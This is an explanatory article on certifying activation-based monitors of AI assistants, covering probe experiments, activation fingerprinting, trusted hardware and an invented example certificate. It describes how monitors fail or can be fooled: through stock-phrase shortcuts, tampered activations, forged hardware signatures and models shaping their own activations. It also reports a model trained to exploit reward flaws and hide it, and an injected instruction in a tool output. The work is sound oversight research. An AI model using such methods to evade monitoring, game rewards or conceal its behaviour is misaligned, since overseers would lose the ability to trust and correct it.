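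Because α is random, the transcript contains no information about the label. The vector also enters at the position of the model's answer, too late to change which answer the model gives. A text reader could therefore only guess. The monitors learned to identify the sign, so they must have got it from the activations. Denamganaï's proof that nothing can outperform the transcript doesn't apply here, because it covers only labels that the transcript determines.

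This test is a useful positive control. A monitor that fails it even with a strong vector may have a fault between the activations and the score. But passing shows only that the monitor can read internal state, not that it does so on real cases. Suppose z is (0.6, −0.8) and λ is 3. For the toy probe with weights (2, −1), the injection raises or lowers w·x by 6. Its sign is obvious because the tokens in the earlier examples had values between −1 and 2. The internal difference between a misleading and an honest reply may be much smaller and may vary from one lie to the next.

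The text in the injected-vector test also gives the monitor no shortcut, but the insurer's conversations contain several. A monitor could identify every injected vector and still flag misleading replies in those conversations by detecting the phrase "our records indicate".

A harder version uses vectors that the monitor was not trained on. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding vectors for concepts such as "amphitheaters" to a model and asking whether it detects an injected thought. Models sometimes named the concept, but some reported a thought when there was none. Training improves these results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned by Rivera and Africa detected such injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and named 71.2% of concepts absent from their training, with no false alarms.

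### Predicting whether a hint changed the answer

For a more realistic test, Oldfield and colleagues used sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A model reads an anecdote from an online forum and answers A if the anecdote's author was in the wrong or B if not. The user hints at an answer in one run but not in the other.

Let q* be the hinted answer, q the model's answer with the hint and q_c its answer without it. The label is

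y = 1 if q = q* and q_c ≠ q*

so it marks cases where the hint changed the answer. If the model gives the hinted answer both times, y = 0. Oldfield and colleagues dropped cases where the model didn't follow the hint, so every transcript in the test ends with the hinted answer, and agreement with the hint can't reveal the label. Someone with the transcript and the weights could still find the label by deleting the hint and rerunning the model.

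The monitor's design comes from Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*. It consists of adapters, small sets of extra weights that the researchers add to the model's own:

h′ = (W + m·BA)h

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, BA is the adapter (leaving out a scaling constant), and m is a switch. During the conversation m is 0, so the adapters can't affect the model's computation. Afterwards, the researchers append the question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?", set m to 1, and use the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the score.

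The monitor can use attention to draw on what the model stored at every layer for every earlier token. A probe on a single activation may miss the relevant information because, as Denamganaï points out, later layers also draw on other tokens. But the adapted model can also judge the conversation well from its text alone, so a high score doesn't show whether it used traces of the original decision.

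### The same conversation in another context

Oldfield and colleagues therefore trained three more monitors of the same design on altered versions of each conversation:

- **Paraphrased:** a language model rewrote the anecdote, keeping its meaning.
- **Serialised:** the text stayed the same, but the researchers put all of it into one user message, with tags marking who wrote what.
- **System-prompted:** the conversation stayed the same, but a system prompt before it explained that it was a replay of an earlier run.

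Each monitor was trained and tested on its own version, but the labels always came from the original run. Testing the original monitor on every version would have been less informative, because a drop in performance might only have meant that the format was unfamiliar. The table shows AUROCs averaged over five training runs.

| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
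| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Untrained self-report | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

On Qwen3-14B, the strongest control got about 98% of the original monitor's improvement over chance. The original monitor's largest advantage over the strongest control was 0.014, on Qwen3-32B. On Gemma-4-12B, the advantage was about 0.004, and the 95% interval included zero. An AUROC of 0.96 is therefore very weak evidence that a monitor needs the computation that produced the behaviour.

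Losing the exact wording lowered the monitors' scores much more than losing the original context did. The paraphrased monitors scored 0.07 to 0.10 below the original ones. One likely reason is that the model itself sometimes behaves differently when the wording changes. In about 17% of Qwen3-14B's test cases, the paraphrase changed whether the hint made a difference.

The serialised and system-prompted versions contain every word of the original, so the best explanation for the original monitor's small advantage is that it can extract the same information more easily.

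The controls also don't separate internal state from text. When the same model reads the same anecdote and hint again, it may well form a similar internal state, which the control monitor can detect. A high control score shows that the monitor doesn't need the original run, but not that it relies on surface text.

Dietz and colleagues found something similar with a Llama model that others had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this. Their most accurate monitors reached 96.0% accuracy with the adapters left on while rereading the conversation, which changed the activations. Versions that preserved the original activations reached 84.8% and 87.3%.

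### The answer margin

The answer margin uses only two output probabilities from the original run:

margin = ln p(other answer) − ln p(hinted answer)

If the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 55%, the margin is about −0.2. At 99%, it is about −4.6. A margin close to zero suggests the model could easily have answered differently without the hint.

The margin alone beat the paraphrased monitor on all four models and came within 0.013 of the original monitor on Qwen3-32B. A developer can log it without an activation monitor. A good further test would be to give the serialised monitor the margin as an extra input, since the two together might match the original monitor.

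The margin did much worse in a second experiment, in which a model used a tool to fetch a proposed code change and then accepted or rejected it. The tool's output contained an injected instruction to accept. The monitor saw only cases where the model accepted, and had to predict whether the model would have rejected the change without the instruction. For Qwen3-14B, the original monitor scored 0.94, the best control 0.93 and the margin 0.56. For Gemma-4-12B, the margin scored highest at 0.82 and the original monitor scored 0.80, but the interval for that difference included zero. The Gemma experiment also had less than half as much training data as the Qwen one.

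In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, in which an AI agent predicted whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of three tools for interpreting activations than with the transcript alone. Those tools weren't trained on the prediction task, so the result doesn't contradict the small gains from trained monitors.

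### Cases where a paraphrase changes the label

Averages can hide a larger benefit on difficult cases. Oldfield and colleagues separately examined conversations where the original and the paraphrase had different labels. Every monitor performed worse on these, and the margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The original monitor still had the highest average on all four models, often by more than before.

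The comparison with the paraphrased monitor is unfair here. If the hint changed the model's answer to the original wording but not to the paraphrase, a monitor that correctly detects what happened in the paraphrased run will be wrong about the original. Every case has this conflict because of how the cases were selected. The serialised and system-prompted monitors are fairer comparisons because they see the original wording.

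In another experiment, the monitor received only the run without the hint and had to predict whether adding the hint would change the answer. The original activations helped here too on Qwen3-14B. Part of their value may therefore come from indicating how easily the model's answer changes, rather than from any trace of a hint having changed it. The insurer's engineers would want to know which of these their monitor detects, because an assistant that is easy to sway hasn't necessarily misled anyone.

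Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know why the original activations help. Their models chose between two single-token answers with written reasoning turned off, so the results may not hold for long tasks, which may have no simple equivalent of the answer margin. They also note that adapting or prompting the model while it produces the transcript could change how much the original activations add.

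### Another model's activations

A more drastic change is to give the same words to a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from the end of the question. Some probes read that model's own activations, while others read those of another model given the same question. If the probes rely on something specific to the model, those that read that model's own activations should predict more accurately.

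On the full test sets, another model's activations predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well as its own activations did, for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on maths. One reason is that the models often succeeded or failed together, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A probe that detects whether Gemma knows an answer can therefore predict fairly well whether Llama knows it.

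Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage on factual questions, but still had none on maths questions. The factual advantage was close to zero in early layers and grew with depth, which would fit a signal that comes from the model trying to recall the fact.

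The advantage is too small to be much use for monitoring. In an extended comparison with a fourth, larger model, Gemma's own activations beat the best alternative by 0.034 on one set of trivia questions, or 6.8% of the distance from the alternative's score to a perfect 1. Those figures imply AUROCs of only about 0.53 and 0.50. As with paraphrases, the selection also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any signal it detects about its own model's success leads to the wrong prediction in every case.

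Much of the original probe's signal on factual questions came from the topic. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, ran that list through the model and trained a new probe on the resulting activations. On the three factual datasets, the new probe kept 54–75% of the original's improvement over chance. On one set of school maths problems, it did no better than guessing.

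Dietz and colleagues tried to separate the same influences by swapping system prompts, so that a reply written under a biased prompt appeared under a neutral one and vice versa. The swap lowered accuracy by 9.2 points when a Gemma model reviewed its own replies, and by 4.5 points when it reviewed replies from Qwen. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. That estimate is valid only if the two sets of replies are otherwise equally sensitive to the swap, and they call it approximate.

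### Deleting what the probe found

Researchers also change the computation by deleting information from the activations and letting the model continue. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed this as a way to find out whether a model uses a property that a probe can detect. The simplest version removes the probe's direction w from an activation h:

h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w))w

For the toy probe, w is (2, −1) and h might be (1, 0). Then w·h is 2 and w·w is 5, so deleting the component of h along w gives h′ = (0.2, 0.4). The probe's weighted sum is now zero, as it would be for any activation after this deletion. Researchers often conclude that the model needed the deleted information if its behaviour changes, and that it wasn't using the information if its behaviour stays the same.

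*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the information may still be there. Suppose a model stores a bit y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The model's behaviour then depends on which copy it uses.

Jiang found this pattern in small models that tracked how deeply brackets were nested or whether a string contained an odd number of 1s. In 58 of 60 trained models, a new probe trained after one deletion was within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy. In one bracket model, both probes had an accuracy of 1.000. In one odd–even model, the original probe had an accuracy of 0.987 and the new one 0.988.

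Refitting the probe is therefore an easy way to check whether the deletion worked. If the new probe beats chance, the researcher can delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does. On the odd–even task and a second task that tracks permutations, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the models' accuracy above chance. Repeated deletion removed 78–98% of it in nine of ten combinations of task and model type, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%.

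The comparison with random directions matters because deleting enough of anything will break a model. In the bracket transformer, removing 100 targeted directions out of 128 eliminated 93% of the accuracy above chance, but removing 100 random ones eliminated 59%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports a case in BERT where random deletions did more damage than targeted ones. Repeatedly deleting information about grammatical relations lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, but random deletions lowered it to 4.7%, so the drop can't show whether BERT used that information. Two methods that delete more selectively lowered accuracy to 79.5% and 86.8%, while equally large random deletions left it near 94%.

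These results affect how to interpret papers reporting that a model encodes information it doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could detect nesting depth in a model, but that deleting the corresponding directions barely affected its performance. By Jiang's argument, we can't conclude from this that the model didn't need depth unless a probe refitted after the deletion also fails to detect it.

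Even a successful deletion removes only what a linear probe can read, and a model may store the same information in a nonlinear form. In Jiang's tests on larger, pretrained models, only 4 of 16 deletions brought the probe down to chance before reaching the limit of 256 directions.

### What the model uses and what the monitor uses

Deletion tests like these measure what the model uses, but a certificate concerns what the monitor uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured both for a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into a small number of features chosen from thousands.

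The researchers ranked the features twice, by how closely each one matched the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings. They then deleted sets of 16 features and measured the effects on the model's answer and the probe's score.

| Features deleted | Answers changed | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
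| Closest to the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Contributing most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Deleting the features closest to the probe's weights affected the probe more than deleting the shared features did, but affected the model less. Deleting the features in the third row, which were chosen partly for how strongly they were active, had the largest effect on both. So the probe and the model rely on some of the same features, but the probe's weights alone don't identify them. Tiwari and colleagues studied mainly one model and one layer. Deleting the shared features mostly changed answers from "True" to "False" without making them more accurate.

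A monitor can serve the insurer's purpose without reading something the model uses. It could read a reliable by-product of misleading replies, even if deleting that by-product left the assistant's behaviour unchanged. Conversely, the assistant may use its representation of "our records indicate" to choose the next words. Deleting that representation would change its replies, but a monitor that reads it would still be detecting a stock phrase, so the content claim would be false.

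The engineers can edit stored activations and rerun only the monitor to find out what it uses. They could train a linear detector for the phrase on honest replies with and without it, then delete the directions the detector uses, refitting it each time, until no linear detector can find the phrase. If the unchanged monitor's AUROC then falls from 0.97 to 0.60, but stays at 0.97 when they delete the same number of random directions instead, the monitor probably depended on the phrase or on something stored in the same directions. To tell which, the engineers could delete the same directions in conversations that never contained the phrase. If the AUROC falls just as far, those directions carried something besides the phrase that the monitor was using.

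## What a credible certificate would have to contain

A certificate for the insurer's monitor would need separate evidence for each of the four claims, because a monitor can satisfy one and fail the others. No published scheme appears to cover all four, but researchers and engineers have built many of the parts, mostly for other purposes. Some requirements therefore have a direct precedent, while others are only inferred from the ways monitors fail.

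The closest relative is a system for proving that a safety check ran. Someone who talks to an AI agent over the internet can't tell whether its developer really runs the advertised guardrail. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address this with a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. It works as follows:

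1. The hardware loads a public program containing the guardrail and computes a hash of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. That program runs the developer's private agent and applies the guardrail to it.
3. The hardware signs a record containing the program's hash and a hash of the user's message and the reply.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with ones computed independently.

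In simulated attacks, this check exposed all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 altered records and all 100 altered replies.

A valid record shows which code ran, but not whether that code works well. If the insurer's monitor had been the guardrail, the hardware would also have signed a record for the version that searches the transcript for keywords. One of the guardrails that Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54% of unsafe content, and they warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety.

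### The boundary and the permitted inputs

The certificate has to state what the monitor may read, precisely enough for a stranger to check. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a tool for running probes on live models in which a declarative specification sets out what to read. For the insurer, the list might be:

- the input to layer 40 of one named model, for every token of the assistant's reply,
- the number of those tokens and the positions where the reply begins and ends,
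- the probe's weights, threshold and settings.

Everything else is forbidden, including file names and the clock.

Such a list records only what was intended, so the certifier also needs evidence that the running program follows it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for documenting where software came from, warns against inferring security from access settings, which it calls "almost impossible to get right and keep right", and requires explicit records instead. At its highest build level, the platform must prevent separate runs from influencing each other and keep the signing key out of reach of the steps the software's producer controls.

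SLSA covers building software, not scoring conversations, so extending its rule to monitors is an inference. The monitor should run in its own process with no access to transcripts or labels, and its code shouldn't be able to write or sign the evidence about the monitor.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to enforce a rule of this kind on AI agents. The system runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to open files or use the network. It keeps the results only if the command broke no rule. It tracks data with taint tags. When a command reads one file and then writes another, the system assumes data flowed from the first to the second, even if none did.

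On two benchmarks, it blocked every attack whose actions it could trace, but also blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. It can't follow data in detail through a database or background service, so the insurer's scoring process should have no connection to either.

The certifier can also compare the permitted list with the files the program opened. in-toto, a framework for checking each step in producing software, supports such records. A guest post by its maintainers for SLSA (2023) includes a sample trace that lists the files opened during a build and their hashes. A trace of the insurer's old scoring job would have shown file names such as `misleading/0412`, and a reviewer would probably have noticed the label in them. But a permitted file can still contain forbidden text, such as saved token IDs, so someone also has to check the contents.

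### Where the activations came from

A credible certificate needs evidence that the stated model computed the activations from the monitored conversation. Limiting the probe to its declared input doesn't rule out tampering with the activations before the probe reads them. For example, a script could overwrite one number in each activation with a text monitor's verdict. The probe would still read only its declared input, and it would pass every swap test because the test holds that input fixed.

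The obvious check is to run the model again and compare. An exact comparison usually fails because of rounding differences. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked the likeliest token. Their method, Activation-DiFR, allows for this noise:

1. The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same k random directions, the rows of a matrix P.
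2. As the model runs, the provider multiplies each activation a by P and sends the k results, which serve as a fingerprint.
3. The verifier feeds the whole conversation through a trusted copy of the model and obtains its own activation â.
4. The verifier computes the distance between the two fingerprints, d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖, averages it over several tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

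In a toy case with one direction, P = (0.6, 0.8), the fingerprint is the dot product of the activation with P. The provider's activation is (1, 0), so its fingerprint is 0.6. Rounding changes the verifier's copy to (1.01, 0), whose fingerprint is 0.606, so the distance between the two fingerprints is 0.006. If the provider had secretly used a cheaper model whose activation was (0.8, 0.3), its fingerprint would be 0.72 and the distance 0.114. A threshold of 0.02 separates the two cases. The real method uses several directions because one can miss a change. For example, adding (0.08, −0.06) to the activation leaves this fingerprint unchanged.

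Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the fingerprints can detect when a provider has rounded the model's weights to 4 bits to save money. Two tokens were enough to distinguish the rounded model from runs of the unrounded model almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999). A subtler change in the precision of the model's stored attention data took up to 20 tokens to detect on the noisiest model. *TOPLOC* (2025), an earlier fingerprinting method, reports detecting every change of model, prompt or precision in its experiments. However, it uses a single threshold for all models, which Karvonen and colleagues found missed small deviations such as rounded weights.

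A matching fingerprint shows that the activations fit the text and the weights, but not that the model wrote the text. A provider could write any reply by hand, run the correct model over it and send matching fingerprints. A conversation edited after the event and processed the same way would still pass the insurer's check. The companion method, Token-DiFR, repeats the model's random draws from a shared seed and compares the resulting tokens with those in the text. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched.

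A fingerprint also doesn't show that the monitor read those activations, because the provider could fingerprint the correct ones and give the monitor others. A simple remedy, which Karvonen and colleagues don't propose, is for the certifier to run the frozen probe on the recomputed activations and compare the score with the logged one. This would also help expose a label hidden by shifting the activations by less than the threshold.

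All of this requires the weights and the complete input, including any hidden system prompt. A certifier without access to them must rely on trusted hardware. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics processor to produce signed records of training, evaluation and inference for large language models. The overhead was below 11% for common operations.

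Hardware records of this sort usually describe the software as it was at start-up, so they miss attacks that change a running program. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, describes *EVOLVE*, a system that watches the program as it runs. It marks a run as invalid if anything other than the requested operation writes to the output. This would catch the insurer's fallback if a separate program wrote its verdicts into the score column, but not if the engineers had declared the fallback part of the monitor. With EVOLVE, requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. A probe is closer in size to these models than to a language model.

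The signatures can be trusted only if the hardware keeps its signing keys secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract a signing key from an Intel machine whose official status was fully trusted, and could then sign any record they liked. The attack requires physical access, and Intel and AMD consider it out of scope. But a developer has physical access to its own servers, so a certificate meant to protect buyers from the developer should use machines in a data centre that the developer doesn't control.

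A monitored model may also shape its own activations, which no provenance record rules out.

### A record of the data

The best available template for the evaluation claim is the model info sheet that Kapoor and Narayanan designed to expose leakage. It has 21 questions, and the answers make up three arguments: that the test set never interacts with the training data, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population the claim is about. They applied the sheet to the four flawed civil-war papers and found that it would have revealed every type of leakage they had identified.

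The insurer's engineers would need to record how they assigned customers to training and testing, what kind of misleading reply the monitor is meant to catch, whether any test conversation contains an instruction to mislead, and how many conversations they dropped because reviewers disagreed. Given the problems with probes, they should also record who or what produced each label and what the labeler had read. They should also list every layer, probe design and threshold they tried, because the best score from 80 attempts overstates how well the monitor works.

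An outsider should be able to reconstruct the split. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) shows one way, which is to fix the exact version of each dataset and assign rows with a deterministic function of their content. The insurer should apply such a function to the customer's number instead of the row's content, so that rewordings of one reply stay on the same side of the split.

An info sheet is still only the developer's statement. According to Princeton University's project page, the sheets can't prevent false claims, and checking them requires a reproducible analysis. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a wrong answer may give reviewers false assurance, although a precise wrong answer is easier to challenge than no answer. The certifier therefore needs the code and data as well as the sheet.

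### Tests with pass marks fixed beforehand

A developer who sees the results before choosing the pass mark can nearly always find one that the monitor passes. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) is a good model of how to avoid this. It used a simple symbolic environment to test whether a language model's activations carry information about the path the model did not choose. Sion registered the criterion in advance and used the sealed test set only once. The probe failed because its paired accuracy was 0.020 on 293 pairs, compared with 0.195 for a baseline given the text and the model's choice.

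Sion's next experiment shows that a pass mark can be wrong even when it is set in advance. The original plan assumed a 25% chance of getting both members of a pair right by luck, as with two coin tosses. Simulations showed that a strategy that tends to give the two members opposite answers can reach 50% without any real information, so Sion changed the criterion before collecting the data. The insurer's matched pairs have the same problem, because a monitor that flags one reply in each pair at random gets half of the pairs right.

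Sion also states the strongest conclusion that each type of comparison allows. A certificate should do the same for each test:

| Claim | Test that bears on it | Basis for the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Random and targeted swaps, plus a proof for the scoring code where feasible | Inferred from the definition of noninterference |
| Evaluation | One run on a sealed test set, plus the data record | Sion; Kapoor and Narayanan |
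| Content | Rewordings and matched pairs, both required | Published experiments use each; requiring both is an inference |
| Added value | A text reader trained on the same labels, with and without activations | Hewitt and colleagues' formula; the training condition is an inference |

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) is a partial precedent for the training condition. It compares a probe with an untrained text monitor and a word-counting classifier trained on the same labels as the probe, and scores all three on the same cases. This separates the benefit of training from the benefit of using activations.

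The test cases should come from the insurer's own conversations, because a classifier's performance on one kind of violation may not predict its performance on another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that a widely used safety classifier flagged 85% of violations in a curated set but only 54% of malicious instructions in an agent benchmark, at similar false-alarm rates (9% and 10%).

Someone other than the developer should hold the test set and run the tests. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that modelling competitions already do this, with impartial organisers who keep the test data from contestants. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would reveal only the final result to each side, which might help if the developer won't share its weights and the tester won't share the test set.

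The order of events also matters, and in-toto's method is well suited to checking it. A project's owner signs a layout that lists each step and who may perform it, and each person's work produces a record that can be checked against the layout. The insurer could use a layout that requires its engineers to freeze the probe and threshold before the tester opens the sealed conversations.

### An invented certificate

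The certificate below is invented, and so are all its numbers. An outside tester fixed the pass marks before seeing any results.

| Claim | Test | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | 3,000 random swaps of text and labels | No score changes | 0 changes | Pass |
| Channel | 200 conversations with activations deleted | "No score" every time | 200 of 200 | Pass |
| Channel, positive control | The same 3,000 swaps on an old version with the keyword mask | At least 2,700 changes | 2,914 changes | Control worked |
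| Evaluation | AUROC on 1,000 sealed conversations | At most 0.03 below the advertised 0.84 | 0.83 | Pass |
| Content | 200 flagged misleading replies, reworded | At least 180 still flagged | 74 | Fail |
| Content | 400 matched pairs | At least 320 pairs right | 52 | Fail |
| Content, positive control | A language model reading the same pairs | At least 360 pairs right | 391 | Control worked |
| Added value | Adding activations to a language model fine-tuned on the same labels | 95% interval for the gain above zero | AUROC from 0.88 to 0.89; interval −0.01 to 0.03 | Not shown |

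None of the 3,000 swaps changed the score, which puts a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the share of random swaps that would. A faulty test script that failed to replace the text would also have reported no changes, so the test needed a positive control. The script passed it by detecting score changes in the old version, which is known to read the text. Random swaps could still miss a rare trigger, so the channel verdict also depends on the evidence that the scoring process had no access to transcripts.

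A pair counts as right only if the monitor flags the misleading reply and not the honest one. The monitor flagged both replies in 212 pairs, neither in 118, only the misleading one in 52 and only the honest one in 18. It therefore flagged 230 of the 400 honest replies. In the 70 pairs where it flagged only one reply, it was right 52 times, so its flags probably carry some information about whether a reply is misleading, but far too little to use.

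The rewording test suggests that the monitor relies on phrases such as "our records indicate", because 126 of the 200 replies fell below the threshold after the tester removed them. The AUROC of 0.83 can still be accurate, since those phrases usually go with misleading replies in ordinary conversations. The language model's 391 correct pairs show that the labels were sound and that the task was possible from the text alone.

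The certificate should give four verdicts and no overall grade. SLSA likewise uses separate tracks for unrelated areas of security. A buyer who saw only the word "certified" could easily take the most impressive number in the table, the 3,000 clean swaps, as evidence that the monitor detects misleading replies. A fair summary would be that in every test the score depended only on the declared activations, but that the monitor is unsuitable for catching misleading replies that avoid stock phrases.

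### Whether it is worth the cost

Most of the checking is computationally light. The 16-bit activations for a conversation of median length in the Beam test set take up about 200 megabytes, so 3,000 such conversations need roughly 600 gigabytes. Rerunning a linear probe on them takes very little compute. To check where activations came from, the verifier processes each finished conversation in one pass, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

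Continuous proof costs more. Jin and colleagues needed a server at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $1,700 a year instead of $90, and delays rose by 34% on average. Their agent called its language model over the internet, so the price doesn't include running a large model on trusted hardware. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

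People's time may well be the largest expense. If two people each spend five minutes checking every matched pair, 400 pairs take about 67 hours of work in total. A developer with a small budget could start with the data record and the swap test, and make no content claim until it can afford the rest.

A more basic objection is that a monitor that works is useful, whatever information it relies on. This is mostly right for a first filter that takes little compute, where the buyer most needs the evaluation claim and a realistic false-alarm rate.

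If an insurer buys an activation monitor as a second source of evidence and it secretly calls the insurer's text monitor, the two make the same errors and the insurer has paid for nothing. The channel claim rules out this arrangement, but a probe that detects the same phrases as the text monitor could still share many of its errors. The content claim also matters because a routine update to an assistant's writing style could remove the stock phrases such a probe relies on.

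### When a certificate lapses

A certificate applies to particular files, so it should list the hashes of the model's weights, the probe and the scoring program. The insurer's system can compare them each time it starts and treat the monitor as uncertified if any of them differs. How much the tester has to repeat depends on what changed:

- **The model's weights.** The tester has to repeat nearly everything. Tsatsos's experiments showed that an update can raise a probe's false-alarm rate even when its AUROC barely changes. Even the random swaps need repeating, because they sampled the old model's activations. A proof that covers every possible activation would survive.
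- **The scoring code or its libraries.** The channel tests need repeating. If the new code gives the same scores on stored activations, the other results still hold.
- **The hardware or numerical precision.** The tester can rerun a sample of conversations and check whether any flags change.
- **The threshold.** The false-alarm rate and both content tests depend on it, but AUROC doesn't.
- **The text monitor used for comparison.** Only the added-value claim lapses.

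Even if every file stays the same, the sealed conversations might stop being representative of the conversations being monitored. For example, the insurer might start selling travel policies, or its customers might begin to write in another language. Hashes can't detect this, so the certificate also needs an expiry date. SLSA similarly calls for recurring certification of the platforms that build software. A sensible date depends on how fast the insurer's business changes, and there is no published evidence on how long a probe's test results stay accurate in use.
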